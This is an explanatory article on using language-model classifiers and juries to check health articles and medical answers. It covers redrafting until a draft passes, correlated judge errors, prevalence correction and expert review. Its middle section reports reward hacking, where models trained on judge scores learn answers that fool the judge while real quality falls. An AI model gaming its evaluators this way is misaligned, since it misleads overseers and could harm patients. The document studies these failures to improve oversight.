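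The sample is small, and the kappa between the two clinicians was only 0.47. Afrasyab suggests that they may have been following different but defensible policies, one asking for details before advising and the other accepting conditional advice. The deletions were also crude. Of the 33 shortened messages behind the sample, 24 broke off mid-word, and seven were writing or administrative tasks that weren't mainly about clinical uncertainty. Afrasyab was the sole author, funded the study through a company, and served as a third rater. The firmest result is the comparison with the stricter clinician, which doesn't depend on Afrasyab's labels.

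General health articles are always written without the reader's medical history. A judge that too readily accepts confident advice given without that history will tend to pass sentences like the one in the migraine example that tells readers to start with 40 mg twice a day.

### Rewriting until the text passes

Organisations can send a flagged article back to the generator for another draft. Suppose all 400 violating articles in the running example would violate in every draft, perhaps because the brief asks for a claim that the rules forbid. Suppose also that the classifier catches each violating draft independently 90% of the time. The probability that at least one of $n$ drafts gets through is

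$$1 - 0.9^n$$

| Drafts allowed | Chance that a violating article passes | Violations published (of 400) | Compliant articles still flagged (of 9,600) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 40 | 480 |
| 2 | 19% | 76 | 24 |
| 3 | 27% | 108 | 1 |
| 5 | 41% | 164 | 0 |
| 10 | 65% | 260 | 0 |

With ten attempts, the organisation publishes about 260 violations instead of 40. The classifier still catches 90% of violating drafts, but the process stops only 35% of violating articles.

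This would look like progress in the usual statistics. The share of articles that end with a pass rises from 91.6% to 98.6%. Almost every article still flagged after ten drafts really is a violation, so anyone who checks the flags will conclude that the classifier has become more precise.

The harm from redrafting depends on why articles break the rules and why the classifier misses violations. If every draft has the same 4% chance of a violation, whatever the article, redrafting does almost no harm. About 0.44% of the drafts that pass will be violations, or about 44 in 10,000 published articles. If every draft of an article makes the same violating claim, and the classifier's verdict depends only on that claim, the 40 violating articles it misses pass at the first attempt and the other 360 never pass. Redrafting does the most harm when the violation persists across drafts but the verdict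 changes with the wording.

A real collection of articles would contain both violations that persist across drafts and violations that the generator fixes. If half of the 400 violations persist and the generator fixes the other half on its second attempt, allowing up to ten drafts per article would let through about 150 violations. An organisation can't work out its own proportions if it stores only the draft that passed, so it should keep every draft with its verdict. An article that failed nine times and then passed is much more suspect than one that passed at the first attempt.

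### An evaluation loop for medical answers

Some systems also tell the generator what the judge objected to. *Improving the Safety and Trustworthiness of Medical AI via Multi-Agent Evaluation Loops* (Ghafoor, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system on 900 prompts designed to elicit unsafe medical answers. DeepSeek R1 and Med-PaLM each answered all the prompts. For every answer, Llama 3.1 counted violations of the American Medical Association's nine ethical principles, and Phi-4 rated the risk from 1 to 5. An answer passed if it had at most two violations and a risk rating of 1 or 2. Otherwise, the generator received a revision plan and tried again, for up to five rounds.

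| | DeepSeek R1 | Med-PaLM |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompts with a passing answer | 94.2% | 91.8% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.34 | 2.67 |
| Reduction in ethics violation score | 89.1% | 85.4% |
| Risky answers reduced to level 1 or 2 | 92.1% | 90.6% |

These results are weaker evidence of safety than they appear, because the models that controlled when the loop stopped also supplied the final scores. An answer could pass only if it had a low violation score and a low risk level. The 95% of DeepSeek R1's final answers at risk level 1 or 2 therefore mostly reflects the 94.2% pass rate. If Llama 3.1 and Phi-4 both missed a danger, the loop would have stopped and recorded a success.

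Some answers may also have passed by chance. The researchers ran the evaluators at a setting that lets their output vary, so an answer close to the threshold could fail in one round and pass in the next without becoming safer. The published counts also contain an error, because the numbers of answers that passed in each round add up to all 900 prompts, even though 52 of DeepSeek R1's answers and 74 of Med-PaLM's reportedly never passed.

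Many of the revisions were probably real improvements. The prompts invited harmful answers, and a generator can often remove an obviously dangerous instruction when told to. But an answer can become less risky by becoming less useful, and Ghafoor and colleagues didn't measure whether the final answers still helped the person asking. They acknowledge that the evaluators' judgments aren't ground truth and need checking against clinicians' labels. A direct test would have clinicians read the first and last drafts in random order, without seeing the scores.

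### Training a generator to score well

Training a generator on a classifier's scores creates the same pressure, but its effects last longer. The generator learns to write whatever scores well, including text that the classifier scores highly by mistake. Reward over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the score after real quality has stopped improving or begun to fall.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one large scoring model in place of human raters and trained smaller models to imitate it. As they optimised text for a smaller model's score, that score kept rising, while the larger model's score rose at first and then fell. This happened both when they trained the generator and when they selected the highest-scoring of many drafts.

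Recent studies have found similar effects in medical models trained with rubrics, where a judge marks each criterion on a checklist as met or unmet and the generator learns from the total. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical prompts, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no influence on the training, checked the results.

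Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel of three models on 83% of medical criteria. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at criteria that GPT-4o-mini had just begun to mark as met. All three panel models rejected 39% of these early in training and 65% later. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate check, the trained model lost a quarter of its earlier gain by the end of training.

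GPT-OSS-120B, which had agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, did much better. The panel rejected between 15% and 21% of the criteria it newly marked as met, with no upward trend. However, strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but without it they preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

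*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an even larger gap. After training, a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the kind of rubric used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required the answer not to bury the referral in text. RuscaRL, a rubric-based training method from 2025, led to a similar fall on the physicians' criteria.

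In explaining the damage, Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise faults that the rubric doesn't mention, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* emphasises how the points are added up. If every criterion earns points separately, a model can make up for missing the most important one by meeting several easy ones. In that study, grouping the same criteria so that a model earned points only by meeting a whole group recovered about a third of the loss, so the way points are added matters but can't be the whole explanation. This is another reason for a compliance classifier to treat any failed criterion as a violation instead of averaging the criteria.

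Language models did the scoring in both studies, so neither shows exactly what clinicians would have thought. Shared errors could mean the true damage is larger than measured. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the loss looked smaller when the scoring model came from the same family as the training judge. That model's scores also differed more from those of another company's model after training. Before training, the same-family model passed answers on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria where the other model failed them. After training, this rose to nearly half.

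An organisation can create this pressure without training a model. Suppose it compares two prompts for its generator and keeps the one with fewer flags. With prompt A, 4% of articles contain violations, and the classifier catches 90% of them. With prompt B, 6% do, mostly because they omit warnings, and the classifier catches only 40% of them.

| Per 10,000 articles | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---:|---:|
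| Violations | 400 | 600 |
| Articles flagged | 840 | 710 |
| Violations missed | 40 | 360 |

The organisation chooses prompt B because it has fewer flags, and publishes nine times as many violations. The same thing can happen gradually if staff keep adjusting a prompt to raise the pass rate. Staff need experts to label articles from each candidate prompt. Otherwise, they will be choosing prompts partly because the classifier misses their violations.

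### How much a second judge adds

Adding a second judge could reduce the number of missed violations. Suppose it has the same 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity as the first, and an article passes only if both judges pass it. Each judge misses 10% of violations, so if their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same violation 1% of the time. Out of 400 violations, that leaves four misses instead of 40.

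Misses are rarely unrelated. If each judge misses a share $m$ of violations and $\phi$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

$$m^2 + \phi\, m(1-m)$$

The table assumes that false alarms are correlated to the same degree as misses.

| Correlation between the judges' errors | Violations both miss (of 400) | Compliant articles that at least one flags (of 9,600) |
|---:|---:|---:|
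| 0 | 4 | 936 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 845 |
| 0.4 | 18 | 754 |
| 0.6 | 26 | 662 |
| 1 | 40 | 480 |

At a correlation of 0.4, the second judge catches 22 of the 40 misses instead of 36. Adding the second judge may still be worthwhile, but experts will have 274 more false alarms to read.

Kohli measured correlations of about this size. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 pairs of sentences with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes, where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation:

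$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

The nine judges therefore provided about as much information as two independent ones. With the same average correlation, adding more judges could not raise that equivalent number above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for its best member. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, unanimous mistakes would have been extremely rare.

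Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. Errors had a correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better result, in which ten openly available judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, but changing the family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors there either. LRBTC, which pairs two Gemini models, may therefore not be much worse off than systems that combine models from different companies.

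Neither study tested health texts. People also disagreed on many of Kohli's sentence pairs, so some "errors" were differences of opinion. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

A single correlation can also hide the worst cases. Suppose again that 30 of the classifier's 40 misses are false claims that all the models have learned. A second judge would catch nearly all of the other ten, but even ten judges would still miss the 30.

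### When juries have matched clinicians

The most favourable evidence for using juries of language models in medicine comes from *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026). It concludes that a calibrated jury is a "trustworthy and reliable proxy" for clinicians in benchmarking medical AI. Panels of two specialists agreed on a diagnosis for each of 300 cases from South African public hospitals. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 then compared 3,334 diagnoses by ward doctors and language models with the panels' diagnoses. Each model gave scores from 1 to 5 for the diagnosis, the list of alternatives considered, the reasoning and patient safety. The jury's score was the average of the three models' scores.

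The panels scored 330 of these diagnoses. The jury scored them more strictly, by 0.9 to 1.3 points on average, but ranked them in a broadly similar order. The researchers then calibrated the jury's scores with isotonic regression, which finds the best conversion between two scales without reversing the order of any scores. After calibration, the jury's average scores matched the panels', and its ranking of eight sources of diagnoses was close to theirs.

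The researchers also had separate panels rescore 30 of the diagnoses. On nearly every measure, the calibrated jury agreed with the original panels at least as well as the new panels did. Like the jury, however, the new panels didn't have the full case files, so they were at a disadvantage compared with a clinician who did.

The safety results need more caution. The researchers counted a severe error when the original panel considered a diagnosis dangerous (a safety score of 1 or 2) and another evaluator scored it at least three points higher. The jury made this error on 4.2% of dangerous diagnoses and the rescoring panels on 16.7%, but the panels' figure comes from only one or two errors. The jury's figure comes from its scores before calibration, which were about 0.9 points lower on safety than the panels'. Lower scores make this kind of error less likely, so the jury's rate needs to be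 measured again after calibration.

The jury made these severe errors at a rate of 4.2%, compared with 3.2% for o3 and 7.4% for Gemini. At least one model made a severe error on eight diagnoses. On five of those, at least two models did, and averaging can't correct an error that most of the jury makes.

Other results are mixed. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a ten-model jury agreed with a panel of physicians much more closely than any of its member models did. In Rwanda, combining judges helped little. MedHELM's jury matched clinicians only about as well as clinicians matched one another. In Afrasyab's study, accepting answers approved by at least two of the four judges gave a kappa of 0.30 with the stricter clinician, while Grok alone reached 0.55 and requiring all four to approve gave 0.56. With only 50 answers, these differences could be due to chance. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews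 part of this evidence and recommends keeping physicians as the main reference and validating a judge separately on each criterion.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the judges' tasks. Rouillard's jury received the specialists' diagnosis and reasoning for every case, so it mainly had to compare two answers. MedFactEval's judges had to check whether a summary contained particular facts. The judges in Rwanda and in Afrasyab's study had to decide for themselves what a good answer would be, so errors they had all learned were much more likely to affect their judgments. Access to the specialists' answers may also explain why Rouillard and colleagues found no sign that models favoured their own provider's diagnoses; the estimated difference was at most 0.04 points on the five-point scale. To recreate these conditions for 10,000 new articles, a publisher would need experts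 to describe what each article should contain, so experts would still do much of the work.

Calibration explains some of the rest. It can correct a jury that is consistently too strict, as Rouillard's was, much as changing the pass mark would, but it can't separate a sound article from a false one if the jury gives both the same score. A calibration fitted to ordinary articles may also stop working once the generator has learned to get high scores. In Rouillard's study, nobody had trained the diagnosing models on the jury's scores or let them try again until they passed.

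How many errors are acceptable also depends on what the jury is used for. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), the companion study, used this jury to compare ten models, where more errors are acceptable than in deciding what to release. Rouillard and colleagues also used its scores to find hospital cases for specialists to review. The lower the jury's safety score, the more likely the specialists were to disagree with the ward doctors' diagnosis. This is good evidence for using a jury to help choose which cases experts review, but the study didn't test whether a jury could decide what to publish without them.

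Adding a check that makes different mistakes can improve a release gate more than adding another accurate judge. Suppose a program that compares doses and warnings with the approved label catches only 60% of violations, but its misses are unrelated to the classifier's. It would catch 24 of the classifier's 40 misses and leave 16. A second language model that catches 90% of violations would leave 18 if the correlation between the two models' misses were 0.4, and 26 if it were 0.6.

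## Estimating the true violation rate from a small expert sample

An organisation may need to know what share of its articles break a rule, for example to report it to a regulator or compare two generators. The classifier has already checked every article, so its flag rate is the easiest figure to quote. In the running example, however, the flag rate is 8.4%, more than twice the true violation rate of 4%. Experts could measure the rate properly, but they usually have time for only a few hundred articles. Two statistical methods combine the classifier's many imperfect verdicts with a few expert ones to estimate the true rate.

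### Correcting the flag rate

Rogan and Gladen published the older method, for medical screening tests, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Flags consist of caught violations and false alarms, so with sensitivity $Se$, specificity $Sp$ and prevalence $p$, the flag rate $f$ is

$$f = Se \cdot p + (1-Sp)(1-p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

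$$p = \frac{f + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

In the running example this is (0.084 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.034 / 0.85, which is 4%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to LLM judges and provides a confidence interval for it. The correction's main advantage is that an organisation can reuse old labels when the violation rate changes. If the next batch contains 10% violations, the classifier will flag 13.5% of it, and the formula will convert that to 10% without new expert review.

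The correction works only if the classifier's error rates stay the same. In the earlier example, sensitivity fell unnoticed to 60% and the flag rate fell to 7.2%. A correction that still uses 90% sensitivity gives an estimated violation rate of (0.072 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 2.6%. The organisation would report that violations had fallen by a third when the true rate was still 4%.

Comparisons between generators can go wrong in the same way. In the previous section, prompt B produced more violations than prompt A (6% against 4%) but fewer flags (7.1% against 8.4%). Correcting both flag rates with prompt A's error rates gives estimated violation rates of 2.5% for B and 4% for A, so B still looks better, and the gap grows from 1.3 percentage points to 1.5.

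The gap grows because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which also magnifies any mistake in the numerator. The effect can be large when the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Sensitivity + specificity − 1 was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Fiedler recommends measuring this value separately for each model before trusting a corrected comparison.

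When violations are rare, a small error in the specificity estimate can greatly change the corrected rate. If the correction assumes a specificity of 95% but the true figure is 94%, the classifier flags 96 more compliant articles, and the corrected rate rises from 4% to 5.1%. If the flag rate falls below 5%, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to compare points made in different peer reviews, reports negative results as zero. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses a model to find pregnancies in police crash reports, warns that the corrected count becomes meaningless when only about one report in a thousand is a true case. It therefore applies the correction only to reports selected by an earlier screening step, of which 78% were true cases.

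### A corrected rate for clinical answers

A recent health study shows how uncertain a corrected rate can be. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) used GPT-5.4-nano as a judge to flag answers that gave a definite diagnosis or plan without enough information. It flagged 49.3% of 1,200 answers written with a standard prompt. Three physicians then reviewed a separate sample with 66 usable answers, and a majority judged six of them unsafe. The model had flagged all six, but also 45% of the safe ones.

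With a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 55%, the corrected violation rate for the standard prompt is about 8%. But the 95% confidence interval for specificity is 42% to 67%, which gives corrected rates from zero to 24%. That range doesn't include the uncertainty in sensitivity, which was estimated from six answers.

Afrasyab also tested a prompt that made the models list missing evidence before answering. The judge flagged 24.7% of those answers, for which the same formula gives an estimated true rate of −37%. A judge with a specificity of 55% would have flagged at least 45% of them, so its specificity must have been higher with the new prompt, at least 75%, and no single set of error rates fits both prompts. Afrasyab doesn't apply the correction, and recommends using such scores to judge the direction of a change rather than as absolute rates.

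### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, doesn't need the classifier's sensitivity or specificity. Experts label a fresh random sample of the articles. The organisation subtracts the classifier's flag rate on the sample from the experts' violation rate, and adds the difference to the classifier's flag rate on all the articles:

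$$\hat p = f_{\text{all}} + (e_{\text{sample}} - f_{\text{sample}})$$

On a typical sample from the running example, the experts find 4% violations and the classifier flags 8.4%, a difference of −4.4 points. Adding that difference to the classifier's overall flag rate, also 8.4%, gives an estimate of 4%. If the classifier's sensitivity falls to 60%, it flags 7.2% both on the sample and overall, so the difference becomes −3.2 points and the estimate is still 4%. Classifier errors of any kind don't bias the estimate, as long as the sample is random.

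But an estimate that is right on average can be far off in a single sample. In the running example, this method is noisier than ignoring the classifier and using the experts' labels alone. The variance of one expert label is 0.04 × 0.96, or about 0.038. The variance of one expert-minus-classifier difference is 0.052 − 0.044², or about 0.050, where 0.052 is the share of articles on which they disagree. In both cases, dividing by the number of labels gives the variance of the estimate. (The classifier's overall flag rate adds no uncertainty here because it has read all 10,000 articles.)

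The classifier adds noise because most of its flags are false alarms. Here are two samples of 500 articles that the organisation might draw:

| | Too many violations | Too many false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Violations, according to experts | 25 | 20 |
| Articles flagged | 47 | 50 |
| **Estimate from experts alone** | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| **Prediction-powered estimate** | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| **Same, with the classifier weighted at 0.42** | 4.6% | 3.3% |

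Both samples contain more flags than the 42 expected. In the first, the extra flags indicate too many violations, so adjusting for them improves the estimate. The second has exactly the right number of violations, so the same adjustment makes the estimate worse.

*PPI++* (2023) deals with this by giving the classifier a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat p = e_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(f_{\text{all}} - f_{\text{sample}})$$

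A weight of 0 ignores the classifier, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive the best weight in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. For a pass/fail classifier that has been run on a very large number of texts, the best weight is the share of flagged texts that are violations minus the share of passed texts that are violations. In the running example that is 42.9% − 0.4%, or about 0.42. Replacing a passed article in the sample with a flagged one raises the expected number of violations by about 0.42, so the adjustment should be that large.

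This weight cuts the variance to about 0.025 per label, 36% less than with the experts alone. Any weight between 0 and 0.85 would give some improvement, but the original method uses a weight of 1. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes, the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight, so an organisation can take the weight from an earlier validation. If that weight turns out to be wrong, the estimate only becomes less precise.

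The table compares the methods for a sample of 500 expert-labelled articles. For the Rogan-Gladen correction, it assumes that the organisation estimates sensitivity and specificity from the same articles.

| Method | Variance per label | 95% margin of error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Experts alone | 0.038 | ±1.7 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 0.068 | ±2.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, unweighted | 0.050 | ±2.0 points |
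| Prediction-powered inference, weighted at 0.42 | 0.025 | ±1.4 points |

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the last three methods always rank in this order of precision unless the classifier is perfect. The Rogan-Gladen correction can be more or less precise than the experts alone, depending on prevalence. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity makes the estimate more precise only if between about 8% and 87% of the articles are violations. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two AI answers, was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

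Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena, treating a random 10% of the human votes as the labelled sample. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% confidence intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the Rogan-Gladen correction, which makes them almost useless. They were 0.35 to 0.44 wide with unweighted prediction-powered inference and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the weighted version. But a standard interval from the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have been about 0.25 wide, so using these judges probably didn't reduce the number of human labels needed. These judges were much weaker than the classifier in the running example.

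### What the classifier is worth in expert labels

With weighted prediction-powered inference, 500 expert labels combined with the classifier give about the same precision as 780 expert labels alone. An organisation satisfied with the precision of 500 labels alone would need only about 320 if it also used the classifier. That saves 180 expert readings, or 30 hours at ten minutes each.

The saving depends on the correlation between the classifier's verdicts and the experts'. The weighted method reduces the variance by the square of that correlation:

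$$\rho^2 = \frac{p(1-p)\,(Se+Sp-1)^2}{f(1-f)}$$

The same classifier is worth much less when violations are rare:

| Prevalence | Reduction in variance | Labels that 500 are worth with the classifier |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 13% | 570 |
| 4% | 36% | 780 |
| 20% | 67% | 1,530 |
| 50% | 72% | 1,810 |

A classifier therefore becomes less useful for measuring a generator as the generator improves or the classifier gets worse. At a prevalence of 4% and a sensitivity of 60%, the reduction falls from 36% to 17%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package that can help an organisation plan how many labels to collect.

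A stratified sample like the one described earlier can save more expert labels. The best split of 500 labels is roughly 200 flagged articles and 300 passed ones, which cuts the variance by about 73%. But 300 passed articles contain only about one missed violation on average. If the experts find none, the estimate will leave out all 40 misses, and the calculated margin of error will be far too small.

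The classifier's verdict can't reduce the number of expert labels needed to estimate the violation rate among articles that have already passed, because all 9,160 have the same verdict. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which an automated judge reported no defects in one batch of a food-ordering assistant's conversations and human review confirmed 23. With no flags, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives zero or less whatever the true rate is. A publisher that releases only passing articles has the same problem. Its published articles have a flag rate of zero but a violation rate of 0.44%, and 500 expert labels would turn up about two violations. If the classifier also returns a score, the organisation could use that instead of the verdict, since lower-scoring passes may contain more violations.

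### Assumptions behind the estimates

Prediction-powered inference needs expert labels for a random sample of the articles whose violation rate the organisation wants to know, so it can't rely on labels from an earlier batch. If the violation rate rises from 4% to 10% and the organisation reuses the old labels, the weighted method gives 6.2%. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives 10%, as Lee and colleagues' analysis predicts, but only if the classifier's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. If they may have changed, the organisation needs new labels for either method.

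Experts can also bias a random sample by skipping difficult articles. In one of Afrasyab's review sets, 21 of the 90 answers dropped out because they were cut off or impossible to judge, and a disproportionate number of these had been labelled unsafe by both automated judges. An organisation should get a second expert's verdict on the skipped articles, or show how the estimate would change if all of them were violations.

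**Correct reference labels.** Both methods treat the experts' verdicts as correct. If the experts overlook a fifth of the violations, a true rate of 4% will be estimated at about 3.2%, however many articles they read. The choice of expert can change the estimate even more. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) used the Rogan-Gladen correction on a model's labels for Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency. The corrected share of "educational" posts was 12.7% with one annotator as the reference and 24.0% with the other. The margin of error doesn't account for disagreement between experts, so an organisation should repeat the calculation with each expert's labels and report the range.

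The expert sample must contain enough violations to estimate their rate. At a prevalence of 4%, a sample of 500 contains about 20 violations, which is barely enough for the usual margin of error to be reliable. A sample of 100 contains about four, and has a 1.7% chance of containing none. Chen and colleagues calculate their intervals on a logit scale, which prevents them from going below zero but doesn't compensate for having too few violations in the sample.

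The shortage is worse for individual criteria. In *TherapyGym* (2026), a benchmark for therapy chatbots, experts labelled 97 items for several kinds of safety violation. They found no violations involving medical advice or medication, so nobody could calculate the judge's sensitivity to these. They found two involving abuse, and the judge caught both, for a reported sensitivity of 100%, but with so few cases its true miss rate could be as high as 78%. In the running example, if 25 of the 10,000 articles are dangerous, a sample of 500 will contain about one, too few to estimate the rate of dangerous violations.

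Even a precise estimate of the violation rate doesn't show which articles are safe. Experts who label 500 articles will find about 20 of the 400 violations. The other 380 or so are in articles that no expert has read, and the classifier has missed about 38 of them.

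## Dividing the review between the classifier and the experts

To keep violations off its website, an organisation has to find them before publication. If it can't afford to have experts read all 10,000 articles, it must choose which ones they read, and whether they see the classifier's result before or after making their own judgement.

So far, the experts' verdict has been the reference label, so it has been correct by definition. But a single reviewer working through a queue will make mistakes. Suppose, to begin with, that a reviewer catches 80% of the violations they read, never objects to a compliant article, and misses violations independently of the classifier.

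### Four ways to arrange the review

The cheapest arrangement sends experts only the 840 articles that the classifier flagged. These contain 360 of the 400 violations, and the experts catch 288, or 72% of all violations. The organisation publishes the other 112, including 40 that the classifier missed and 72 that it flagged but an expert cleared. Deleting every flagged article unread would stop 72 more violations, because experts can overrule correct flags but never see the violations the classifier missed. However, it would also delete 480 compliant articles that the experts clear for publication.

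Experts can instead read all 10,000 articles with the classifier's verdict beside each one. If they catch a share $a$ of the violations it flagged and a share $b$ of those it passed, their overall sensitivity is

$$0.9a + 0.1b$$

If the classifier's verdict doesn't influence the expert, both shares and the total are 80%. A flag may raise $a$ by pointing to the problem, while a pass may lower $b$ by leading the expert to skim. An expert who always agreed with the classifier would reach 90%, more than the 80% the expert reaches alone, but the organisation would have paid for nearly 1,700 hours of reading that didn't improve on the classifier's results.

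A third option is for experts to judge each article first and see the classifier's verdict afterwards. If either can block an article, a violation gets through only when both miss it. That happens to 2% of violations (10% of 20%), so the pair catches 98%, or 392 of 400. The figure depends on independent misses. With a correlation of $\phi$ between the expert's misses and the classifier's, the share that both miss is

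$$0.1 \times 0.2 + \phi\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.02 + 0.12\phi$$

At a correlation of 0.4, similar to what Kohli measured between pairs of language models, the classifier and the expert both miss 27 of the violations, so together they catch 93%. If the expert misses everything the classifier misses, together they catch 90%, the same as the classifier alone.

Letting either the classifier or the expert block an article also blocks the 480 compliant articles that the classifier flags by mistake. A more realistic option is for experts to reread the articles they passed but the classifier flagged. There would be 552 of these, including 72 violations. If experts accept half of the correct flags on second reading, they stop 356 violations in total, or 89%.

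The organisation can also have experts read the flagged articles, those on dangerous topics, and those the classifier only narrowly passed. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 1,000 of the passed articles give doses and that these contain 30 of the 40 violations the classifier missed. Experts who read these and the 840 flagged articles catch 312 violations, or 78%.

| Arrangement | Articles experts read | Violations stopped (of 400) | Compliant articles blocked |
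|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier alone | 0 | 360 | 480 |
| Experts alone | 10,000 | 320 | 0 |
| Experts read flagged articles | 840 | 288 | 0 |
| Experts read flagged articles and those with doses | 1,840 | 312 | 0 |
| Experts read everything, with the verdict shown | 10,000 | Depends on its influence | Depends on its influence |
| Experts judge first, and either can block | 10,000 | 360 to 392 | 480 |
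| Experts judge first, then recheck disagreements | 10,000 | 356, if they accept half the correct flags | 0 |

On these assumptions, routing stops nearly as many violations as experts working alone, with less than a fifth of the reading. But it relies on the organisation knowing where the classifier misses violations.

The classifier's 90% sensitivity is also an assumption. In the German tests by Pakull and colleagues, judges' sensitivity to serious errors in patient letters ranged from 13% to 90%. At 13% sensitivity, experts who read only the flagged content would catch about 10% of violations, while experts who judged everything first would still catch at least 80%.

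### How many errors clinicians catch in AI drafts

Reviewers' catch rates have rarely been measured, and they vary with the kind of error. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a fall of about 88%. If reviewers of health articles did as well, reviewing only flagged articles would catch 79% of violations instead of 72%. Transcription errors are probably easier to catch, though, because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence.

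*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes that found one invented statement, which recorded a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. That detection rate is close to 80%, but it is based on a single error.

The same audit found six omissions. When the six physicians wrote notes on those cases by hand, they left out the same item 21 times out of 36. The researchers took this as a sign that the missing items weren't important. It could also mean that physicians tend to forget the same items the model omits, and so wouldn't notice that they were missing from a draft.

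Evidence from patient portals, where AI drafts replies for clinicians to edit and send, supports the same conclusion. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker to count errors and found 0.69 per draft overall, but only 0.27 in the drafts that clinicians chose to use. Clinicians evidently avoided many of the bad drafts, but the ones they used had relatively more errors of omission, such as failing to refer an urgent case or to say when the patient should seek further help.

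Editing an AI draft doesn't necessarily mean checking it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use before sending them. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) watched nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. Much of the editing adapted generic answers to local practice and patients' expectations. When doctors told the model what to change instead of editing the text themselves, they had less work but introduced errors.

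A reviewer may leave a draft unedited because it is correct or because they didn't check it closely, as *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out. Mass General Brigham reported that 58% of GPT-4's draft replies were acceptable without editing and that 7% would have been unsafe. An organisation therefore can't tell from a low editing rate whether reviewers are catching the unsafe drafts. According to *From authoring to editing*, studies of AI note-taking rarely measure whether clinicians catch errors, and measure time and workload instead.

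An estimate of 80% is therefore plausible for errors visible in the text but probably too high for missing warnings. An organisation can measure its own figure by planting errors in the articles it gives reviewers and counting omissions separately.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency of human reviewers to accept a machine's verdict or draft without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to standard categories. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

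| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

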